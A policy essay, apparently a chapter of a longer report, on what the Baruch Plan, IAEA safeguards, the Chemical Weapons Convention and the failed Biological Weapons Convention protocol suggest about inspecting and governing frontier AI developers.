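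Small clubs get started faster, and Chesterman and Hall would begin their own proposed agency with a coalition of willing states. The Financial Action Task Force began with 16 members. As its reach grew, countries that joined through regional bodies had to follow rules they had hardly helped to write. An AI forum could avoid some of the resentment this caused by giving seats early to countries outside the G7, such as India or Brazil.

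The companies and their critics are closer on enforcement than they seem. Brookings wants governments and civil society to help write the standards, and wants them to be enforceable because voluntary compliance makes a standard "only a suggestion". Lehane agrees that voluntary commitments are not enough and calls for compulsory rules. Both want the US government to lead, but the Trump administration has ruled out compulsory domestic licensing and a global regulator. Görgen reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the companies would have to build their standards body without the government.

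Other governments could still give the standards some force. Britain, France, Japan and Canada have all signed the Paris Declaration, and each could require a recent report from an independent evaluator before a frontier model went on sale in its market. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to weigh the cost of an evaluation against the loss of those customers. The requirement would not cover systems that a company kept for its own research.

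## Nuclear energy: from international ownership to inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Sam Altman has twice held up as a model for AI, inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would run the dangerous plants itself. The experts behind the plan did not believe inspection alone could work. The Soviet Union blocked the plan, and both countries went on to build thousands of bombs. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its inspections have had clear successes and clear failures.

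### Why the experts of 1946 distrusted inspection

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. Historians call their report the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

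The consultants first considered a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors, but rejected it. The early steps towards a power station and towards a bomb are largely the same, so inspectors would have had to judge an owner's intentions. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary police work. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were watching, and would not know to look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them.

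The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines, run the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a mine, that alone would be a danger signal, whatever they said the uranium was for. The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and the consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could do the same.

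Countries and companies would keep the safer activities under licence, including work with medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations. About half of all atomic power would come from the authority's own plants. The authority would spread these plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

The safer power stations were to run on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought nobody could easily turn into a bomb. They were wrong, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Some of the best-informed people in the world had classified a dangerous activity as safe. But they had expected such classifications to change, and wanted the authority to do its own research so that it could keep revising them.

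### Baruch's changes and the order of steps

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan. His version left more of the mining and refining to private industry and subjected violators to "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained that punishment had to be swift because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

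The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each country's own law would set the penalties, and the veto would remain.

Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Baruch's plan started with a survey of uranium supplies, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet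 Union was building its own. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed to discuss the American plan could shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Acheson and Wallace both saw that the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, which didn't require a UN vote. Time reported that by December only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. The commission nevertheless adopted the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

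A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The two countries had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

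Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons for technologies such as AI, but warn that this is a single case. The encouraging lesson is that governments can adopt a radical plan as official policy within months when a technology frightens them, though their support may be shallow. By mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. Domestic politics also got in the way. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress, and the scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of their energy on a domestic atomic energy law.

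The hardest problem they describe is that an inspection open enough to reassure one country may endanger the other. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would in effect draw up a list of targets for American bombers. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI controls, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That was part of it, but Moscow also worried more specifically that it would give up its chance of a bomb while the United States still had some.

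An AI agreement would repeat Baruch's mistake if it began with a survey of Chinese data centres while American companies kept training larger models. Matched steps would be fairer but hard to design. If each government opened ten large data centres on the same day, China might reveal most of its capacity and the United States only a small part, because the United States has about five times as much computing power. It would work better for each to open the same share of its capacity, but the two governments would first have to agree on each country's total.

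### The bargain of 1957 and 1968

President Eisenhower revived the subject in 1953 by proposing a more modest international agency, which would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they did not use that help to make weapons. The IAEA opened four years later. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests, with superintelligence in mind, that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The history supports this, but the partial measures came eleven years after Baruch's speech and did not stop the superpowers' arms race.

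The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the agency its main job. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

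| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan | Agency and treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | All parties, in stages | All parties, from the start | Mainly states without nuclear weapons |
| **Who decides** | The authority, with no veto over penalties | The Security Council, with the veto | The agency's 35-state board, and the Security Council on sanctions |
| **Who checks** | The authority, as owner or manager | A committee under the Security Council | Agency inspectors |
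| **What a violator faces** | Swift international punishment | Penalties under its own law | A report to the Security Council |
| **Where companies sit** | Licensed operators of safer activities | Subject to national penalties | Inspected through their state |

The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, 182 of which had agreements covering all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which plants to open and may withdraw material from inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks only on particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

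This division is a poor model for superintelligence because the treaty puts the heaviest duties on countries that do not have nuclear weapons. Under an AI treaty on the same pattern, inspectors would examine Portugal and Kenya thoroughly and leave most American and Chinese data centres alone. Such a treaty might slow the spread of dangerous models to new countries, but it would do little about the race between the two leading ones.

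### From a declaration to the Security Council

In a state with a full agreement, safeguards work in five steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of each plant. For a new plant, it must do so as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then compare the building with the drawings.
2. The operator divides the plant into areas and measures all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. The state passes the accounts to the agency.
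3. About once a year the operator counts everything on the site. Inspectors audit the books, then weigh and analyse a sample of the material themselves.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved fuel. A broken seal is an anomaly for the agency to investigate, and so is a refusal to let inspectors in.
5. If the state cannot explain an anomaly, the agency's director general takes the case to the board. The board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

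The inspectors establish the facts, and governments decide what to do about them. No member of the board has a veto, so a great power cannot block a finding on its own, but any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can still block sanctions.

The IAEA plans its work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This amount allows for losses during manufacture. The agency's 2022 glossary lists the amounts and how long it takes to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 edition gives the standard goals for detecting a sudden theft or diversion.

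| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

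For metal, the detection goal is longer than the time needed to make the parts, so a well-prepared state could finish them before the agency noticed. The amounts are also open to question. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium instead of the agency's 8, as Moore notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). If the agency did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The choice of a technical threshold is therefore partly a budget decision, and the same would probably be true at an AI agency.

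### One plant's books

Take an invented plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. It has 50 kg at the start of the year, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and counts 54 kg at the end. The agency calls the difference between the books and the count "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock = (50 + 800 − 790) − 54 = 6 kg

The 6 kg may only appear to be missing, because plutonium passes through this kind of plant as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the pipes, and instruments are imprecise. The agency expects a standard error of about 1 per cent, which is 8 kg here, and limits false alarms to 5 per cent or less. If errors follow a bell curve, the alarm should sound only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 × 8, or about 13 kg, so 6 kg would not set it off.

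If someone has taken 8 kg, a full significant quantity, the measured shortfall will vary around 8 kg and exceed 13 kg only about one time in four. The agency counts a 90 per cent chance of detection as high. A theft would have to reach about 23 kg, nearly three significant quantities, to have that chance of showing up in these accounts.

The larger the plant, the harder it is to detect a loss from its annual accounts. At a plant that handles 80 kg a year, the standard error is 0.8 kg, so the loss of 8 kg, or one significant quantity, would be obvious. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg, the standard error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Large plants therefore need seals, cameras and much more frequent counts as well as annual accounts.

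### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Checking a state's accounts of its nuclear material does not reveal material it never declared. Before 1991 inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War, with much wider powers from the Security Council, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. One of its methods used giant magnets and was so inefficient that the United States had largely abandoned it after 1945. The consultants had worried that inspectors would not recognise new methods, but hardly anyone was looking for this old one.

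In response, the agency adopted the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to detect traces of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, and in 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with full agreements. According to an EU statement (2026), the agency could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 2025, and was still evaluating 63 others.

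In North Korea, inspectors detected undeclared plutonium separation, but governments failed to act on the finding. In 1992 the agency analysed samples and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002.

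North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of this in 1993. The Security Council imposed nuclear sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty could make leaving less attractive by requiring a departing state to return the chips and models it had received as a member, although this requirement would still have to be enforced.

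Iran's case is unresolved. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and the IAEA "lost continuity of knowledge" of its enriched uranium, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025). The stockpile exceeded 400 kg, according to the IAEA. Much of it was enriched to about 60 per cent, and 400 kg at that level contains nearly ten significant quantities.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors later returned to many of the undamaged sites, but a year after the attacks the International Atomic Energy Agency still could not account for material at several others. The EU blames this on Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. Other governments may also have noticed that declaring a site makes it easier to bomb, as the Soviet Union feared in 1946.

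### Where the operators stand

Companies have no seat on the agency's board. An operator keeps the records and admits inspectors, but the state signs the agreement and is responsible for violations. Safeguards exist mainly to detect violations by governments, so the agency does not rely only on a national regulator's account of what a company has done.

The rules protect some commercial secrets. A state can ask the agency to treat a sensitive step in a process as a separate accounting area. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out without studying the step itself. An AI inspectorate could borrow this idea and check how much computing a training run used without seeing the model's weights.

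For safety, the operators built their own system. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1989, three years after the much worse accident at Chernobyl, operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Both send engineers from other plants to watch a plant's staff work for a couple of weeks, and INPO also grades each plant.

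*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains why companies took INPO seriously. Another accident at any plant could have ended the American industry, so each company had a stake in the others' competence. Chief executives heard one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and a poor grade could raise a company's insurance costs. The companies could be frank because most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and roughly one a year in the early 1990s, though stricter government regulation also contributed to the improvement.

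INPO's most famous success also depended on the threat of that regulation. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not changed enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives left. Peer pressure was much more effective once a public regulator had shown that it would shut down a reactor.

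INPO and WANO keep their reviews confidential. INPO lets the regulator see its reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold them from a campaign group. Secrecy encourages staff to admit mistakes, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out that other operators consider it badly run. Membership does not guarantee safety either. Tokyo Electric Power belonged to WANO before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. After the disaster, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews.

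The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could copy the peer reviews, but not the conditions that made them work. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and an OpenAI engineer who reviewed Anthropic's training methods would learn a rival's most valuable secrets. Independent evaluators would avoid that problem. But the United States also has no AI regulator that can close a laboratory, so the evaluators could not appeal to one when a company ignored them.

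### How far the analogy holds

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Few companies can make them, and they are easier to account for than plutonium powder. When a plant holds separate items instead of bulk material, the agency expects its records to match the inventory exactly, and inspectors could count chips in the same way. But inspectors could learn little about an owner's plans from the chips themselves, since a hospital could use a chip in the morning and someone could use the same chip to help train a prohibited model that night. Inspectors would have to check how people used the chips as well as who had them, which is close to the task that the consultants of 1946 thought hopeless. Proposals for chip tracking and limits on training are meant to make that task manageable.

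The comparison fails for a model's weights because the equation for the plutonium plant cannot detect copying. When 8 kg of plutonium leaves, the plant has 8 kg less, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. Turning plutonium metal into a bomb part also takes at least a week, while a thief can run a stolen model as soon as they have enough chips. Christoph notes that AI's spread is hard to contain because it is digital. An agency would therefore have to put its effort into preventing theft.

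AI's civilian value gives states a reason to join an international agreement, but it also makes the technology harder to control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer states reactors in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons, and access to frontier models would be a bigger reward. But in the 1940s, Zaidi and Dafoe observe, nuclear energy had no clear economic value and existed in only a few places. Lilienthal's group could propose taking over the whole industry because hardly any of it existed yet. A similar authority for AI would have to absorb parts of some of the world's most valuable companies.

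Nuclear rules also stay useful for decades. Inspectors still use the agency's figures for uranium, which date from 1980 or earlier, because the physics of a bomb has not changed. If the computing power needed to train a given AI model keeps falling at the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, a limit on computing power would be a hundred times too loose after four years. The nuclear agency took six years to write the Additional Protocol after the discoveries in Iraq. AI negotiators would therefore need to let a technical body change the thresholds without a new treaty each time.

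Military advantage also works differently for AI than for nuclear weapons. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, which is why the superpowers could eventually accept limits on their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A government that believes the next model might be decisive will not feel that its current models are enough.

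Private ownership may be the easiest difference between AI and nuclear energy to deal with. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the factories and could have handed them over. With AI, it would have to find out what its companies were doing before it could declare anything to an international agency, so it would first need a national system of licences, records and inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had to build the same kind of system for nuclear material, and many started with far less expertise than the United States has in AI.

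## Chemical and biological weapons: inspecting private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into thousands of private plants, most of which have never been involved with weapons. Chemical companies helped write the rules for these visits and then lobbied the US Senate to accept them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Governments spent six years negotiating a way to add them, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Drug companies had also disliked the draft, and people still disagree about how much that mattered.

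### Which plants inspectors can visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks their compliance. OPCW (2025) reports that by July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

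The inspectors also check that ordinary chemical plants are not making new weapons. The negotiators could not ban every chemical used in weapons, because some have important peaceful uses. Phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The negotiators therefore sorted chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as VX and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains phosgene and other chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The rules also cover plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

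The Verification Annex in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* specifies the quantities at which each duty begins.

| Chemicals at the site | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | 100 g a year, for research and medical production | Every declared facility | 24 hours | No general limit |
| **Schedule 2** | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
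| **Schedule 3** | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| **Unlisted organic chemicals** | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

At the end of 2024, 5,072 sites in 80 countries were open to routine inspection, and the OPCW inspected 200 of them that year. At that rate, a Schedule 2 site can expect a visit about every five and a half years, and a plant that makes unlisted chemicals about every 32 years. If plants were chosen purely at random, one making unlisted chemicals would have a 27 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years. Britain wants the OPCW to return to the 241 industry inspections a year it carried out before the pandemic, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). That would still cover fewer than one site in twenty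 each year.

The treaty also caps the number of inspections a country can receive each year for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, at three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections and one with 1,000 sites only 20, so each site in the second country is much less likely to be inspected. A similar cap in an AI treaty would favour the United States and China, where inspections would matter most.

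### One plant, from declaration to report

Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act, a company that made 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink manufacturers would have to supply information and admit inspectors. British officials collect data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

The government must declare the company's plans for the coming year to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, and must declare what the plant actually did within 90 days after the year ends. The two declarations cover the plant's location and capacity, the quantities it made, and what the chemical was for. Because 40 tonnes is above the 10-tonne inspection threshold for thiodiglycol, the OPCW first inspects the plant within a year after it declares production. The inspectors assess how easily someone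 could misuse the plant and usually draft an agreement on how later inspections will work.

Some years later, on a Monday morning, the OPCW tells the British government that a team will reach the plant on Wednesday. The visit begins with a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then follow the chemical from the raw materials store through the pipes and reactors to the waste tanks, and compare what they see with the production and sales records. They check whether the figure of 40 tonnes is right, whether any thiodiglycol has gone missing, and whether the plant has made a Schedule 1 chemical. They may question staff in the presence of British officials, but they may not operate the equipment. Someone from the plant or the government normally takes any samples or photographs they want.

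After no more than four days, the inspectors write up their preliminary findings and go through them with officials and plant staff. They have ten days to write a final report, and Britain may comment on it before it goes to the OPCW's director-general. The report stays confidential. If it leaves doubts about compliance, the director-general asks Britain to explain. If the explanation is not good enough, the director-general tells the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states.

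The 200 industry inspections in 2024 left no uncertainties on the record, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. Inspectors used chemical sampling in only six. These results suggest that declared plants mostly obey the rules, but, as with nuclear inspections in Iraq, they provide little evidence about undeclared ones. The exporting and importing countries' reports disagreed for 567 of the 807 larger shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in 2023. Governments that tried to keep matching records of AI chip sales could run into the same problem.

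### Protecting trade secrets

A competitor could learn a lot from walking through a chemical plant, so the treaty allows "managed access". The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let only one inspector into a sensitive room. It may ask the team to pick a few buildings at random instead of searching them all. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. These limits let inspectors find out whether the plant has made a nerve agent without exposing trade secrets such as the recipe for a new pesticide.

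A state that withholds access must still make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from the entrance. It may not use managed access to hide a violation. Access must also respect constitutional limits on searches. In the United States, inspectors need a judge's approval for a routine visit if the plant refuses consent, as senators noted in the Congressional Record.

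A Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW handles the information. The OPCW must ask for as little as possible and show it only to staff who need it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and the director-general can waive the legal immunity of anyone who seriously breaks the rules. But the OPCW is not liable if an employee leaks a secret. A chemical company might accept this risk for one production process, but an AI company would be more reluctant to accept it for a frontier model's weights.

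### The inspection that nobody requests

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but any party to the treaty may demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. The OPCW gives as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither of the two states involved may vote. This makes it harder than usual in international enforcement for a government to protect an ally, because it has to assemble 31 votes to stop an inspection.

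The country under inspection may dispute the boundary of the site and negotiate over access, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Meanwhile, they can take air and soil samples around the site and check vehicles as they leave. Traces of a nerve agent are hard to remove completely in four and a half days, but a data centre's operator could delete files or send them abroad in minutes, and watching the gates would not help. An AI treaty would therefore need tamper-resistant records that existed before anyone raised a suspicion.

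The OPCW received no request for a challenge inspection in 2024, and none is known from earlier years. A government that asks for one may have to reveal intelligence, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. It might also face a request in return. States have preferred other methods. Ukraine, for example, invited the OPCW's experts three times to help with suspected attacks. The experts confirmed tear gas in battlefield samples, and the treaty bans its use as a method of warfare.

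The OPCW cannot fill the gap by itself. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes serious allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan but adds that the staff has "no authority to act on its own initiative". An AI agency should be able to open some inquiries without a government's request, because almost any state would suffer consequences for accusing the United States or China.

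Syria shows how much a declaration can leave out. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its weapons, but the OPCW has since raised 26 issues with its declarations, and only seven had been resolved by March 2026. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the former government's programme. The new government cooperates, but when inspectors went to a military base in January to examine 75 suspicious gas cylinders, officials told them the cylinders had been sent to a scrapyard a month earlier.

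### How chemical companies came to support the treaty

In the 1980s the negotiations in Geneva were stuck, partly because nobody knew how to separate chemicals for weapons from chemicals for ordinary use, according to *The Australia Group at 40* in Pearls and Irritations. In 1986 Australia submitted a paper on a trial inspection of a chemical plant, according to CBW Events, an archive of documents on chemical and biological weapons. Such trials let negotiators learn what inspectors needed to see before writing it into a treaty.

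The companies' reputation had suffered because private firms had sold materials to governments that wanted chemical weapons, including Libya's. They were also divided over inspections. In September 1989 Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, brought them together with officials in Canberra. Sixty-five governments took part, according to a statement by the Australian prime minister (Hawke 1989). Industry representatives speaking for 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban on chemical weapons. An Australian industry delegate told the Los Angeles Times that the world's chemical industry had never before made a joint statement on anything (*Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*).

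American companies then helped to draft the rules on inspections and records. Fred Webber, head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators that his members had started with many of the same worries as the treaty's opponents, particularly about proprietary information. He said they had put the rules through "live-fire tests over and over again" (Federation of American Scientists, *Industry, business support CWC*). By the time the Senate debated the treaty, the companies knew roughly what an inspection would cost them.

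Companies had also gained a good deal. The final rules exempt small research laboratories, most dilute mixtures, and sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. The rules also allow managed access, and the treaty forbids members to restrict peaceful trade in chemicals among themselves in ways that conflict with its terms. The limits on trade with non-members gave American companies an even stronger reason to want ratification. From April 2000, members could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other members, and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members needed a certificate from the receiving government stating their use. If the United States had stayed out, its companies would have lost some foreign customers to European and Japanese rivals.

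Opponents thought the treaty would burden businesses without catching cheats. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Heritage Foundation also suspected that the Chemical Manufacturers Association hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. The association did have a commercial motive, but the treaty's trade rules also gave it a reason to support inspections. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997).

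Industry support helped bring the United States into the convention, but it did not make Washington accept the same treatment as other members. The Senate attached conditions, including one that forbids inspectors from sending American samples to laboratories abroad. Congress later let the president refuse an inspection for national security reasons, although the convention gives no such right. The government was also slow to declare its industry's plants. Meanwhile, European countries received close to 60 per cent of industry inspections and complained about it, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

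### The biological treaty that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a short treaty that imposes a complete ban but has no formal way to monitor compliance (Tucker 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
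|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | 193 states | Its member states |
| **Who decides** | All members in conference, and a council of 41 | Meetings of the members, normally by consensus |
| **Who checks** | International inspectors | Nobody, though members exchange yearly reports |
| **What a violator faces** | Loss of membership rights, collective measures, referral to the UN | A complaint to the Security Council |
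| **Where companies sit** | Inspected through their state, and consulted on the rules | Subject to national law |

The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory, but its position softened as the Cold War ended. In 1991 the members asked a group of scientists to study verification, and in 1994 they gave negotiators a mandate for a binding protocol, according to the Arms Control Association. Talks began in 1995. The United States held mock inspections from 1994 to 1996 at vaccine plants, university laboratories and military research sites. But a 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant, arranged by the State Department, was handled badly and left drug companies more wary of foreign inspectors.

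Drug companies had good reasons to worry about inspections. A microbe that produces a valuable medicine can be the trade secret, and a visitor could carry away a sample. The negotiators tried to accommodate the companies. The draft covered only the most relevant facilities and did not require anyone to declare proprietary information, according to a paper from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016). States could take whatever steps they thought necessary to protect secrets, but they had to try to answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

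The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text in March 2001. About fifty countries, nearly all those in the talks, were willing to finish the negotiations on that basis, according to Rissanen (2001). On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. He said that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The negotiating group could not even agree on a final report, the Acronym Institute (2001) noted. At a review conference that winter, the US official John Bolton demanded an end to the talks. The other members, including close American allies, objected, and the conference had to adjourn for 11 months, according to Meier's *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC*.

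### How much did the drug companies matter?

Mahley denied that lobbying had decided the matter. But a German official told the Washington Post that chemical and drug companies had already weakened the rules on inspecting suspect plants (repeated in World Socialist Web Site, 2001). Both could be right, since the companies demanded protection for their secrets, the negotiators weakened the inspections, and the US government then had more reason to doubt that the inspections would catch anyone. The Pentagon and the CIA had their own objections, and the government made the final decision.

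*The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) argues that the talks would have failed even without the American announcement, because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along. That may be true, but the United States ended the talks before anyone could find out. Fifty countries supported finishing the text, which suggests that a deal was possible, though perhaps not a strong one.

The chemical treaty's success may have made the negotiations on biological weapons harder. Dando and Whitby (2025) recount that in 2010 Mahley called the treaty an "albatross" around the negotiators' necks, because many of them took it as their model. Dando and Whitby disagree, according to CBW Magazine (2025). They think the biological weapons convention is unlikely to become stronger soon, but that if a chance to strengthen it arises, it will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

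The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, a trade association, urged the Senate to approve the chemical weapons treaty but was wary of inspections under the biological weapons treaty. Its members objected to inspections that threatened their most valuable secrets, not to inspections in general.

### What carries over to AI companies

Chemical inspectors can look for a fixed list of substances, most of which an honest plant has no reason to hide. Biological inspectors have no check as simple, because a vaccine plant has good reasons to grow dangerous microbes and a weight limit is of little use when a small sample can multiply. AI is closer to biology in this respect, because the same model can help both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to start an epidemic. But the largest training runs need huge data centres, so inspectors could at least use a threshold for computing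 power to decide where to go, as long as someone kept it up to date.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also guards against outdated lists. Its schedules determine what inspectors check, but its ban covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin not on the schedules. The OPCW's director-general replied that such a use would still violate the treaty. An AI treaty could likewise ban dangerous conduct in general terms and use FLOP thresholds only to decide which companies to inspect. A developer that built a prohibited system with computing power below the threshold would then still be breaking the law.

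Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights has the product, as with a drug company's microbe. Inspectors would not need a copy to check the size of a training run. To test for dangerous abilities, they could question the model on the company's own computers, much as chemical inspectors analyse samples on site. Managed access would probably work less well for learning how a company trains its models, since the training methods are also valuable secrets. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see those methods, but they would work for an independent organisation that the company had agreed to admit, not for a foreign government.

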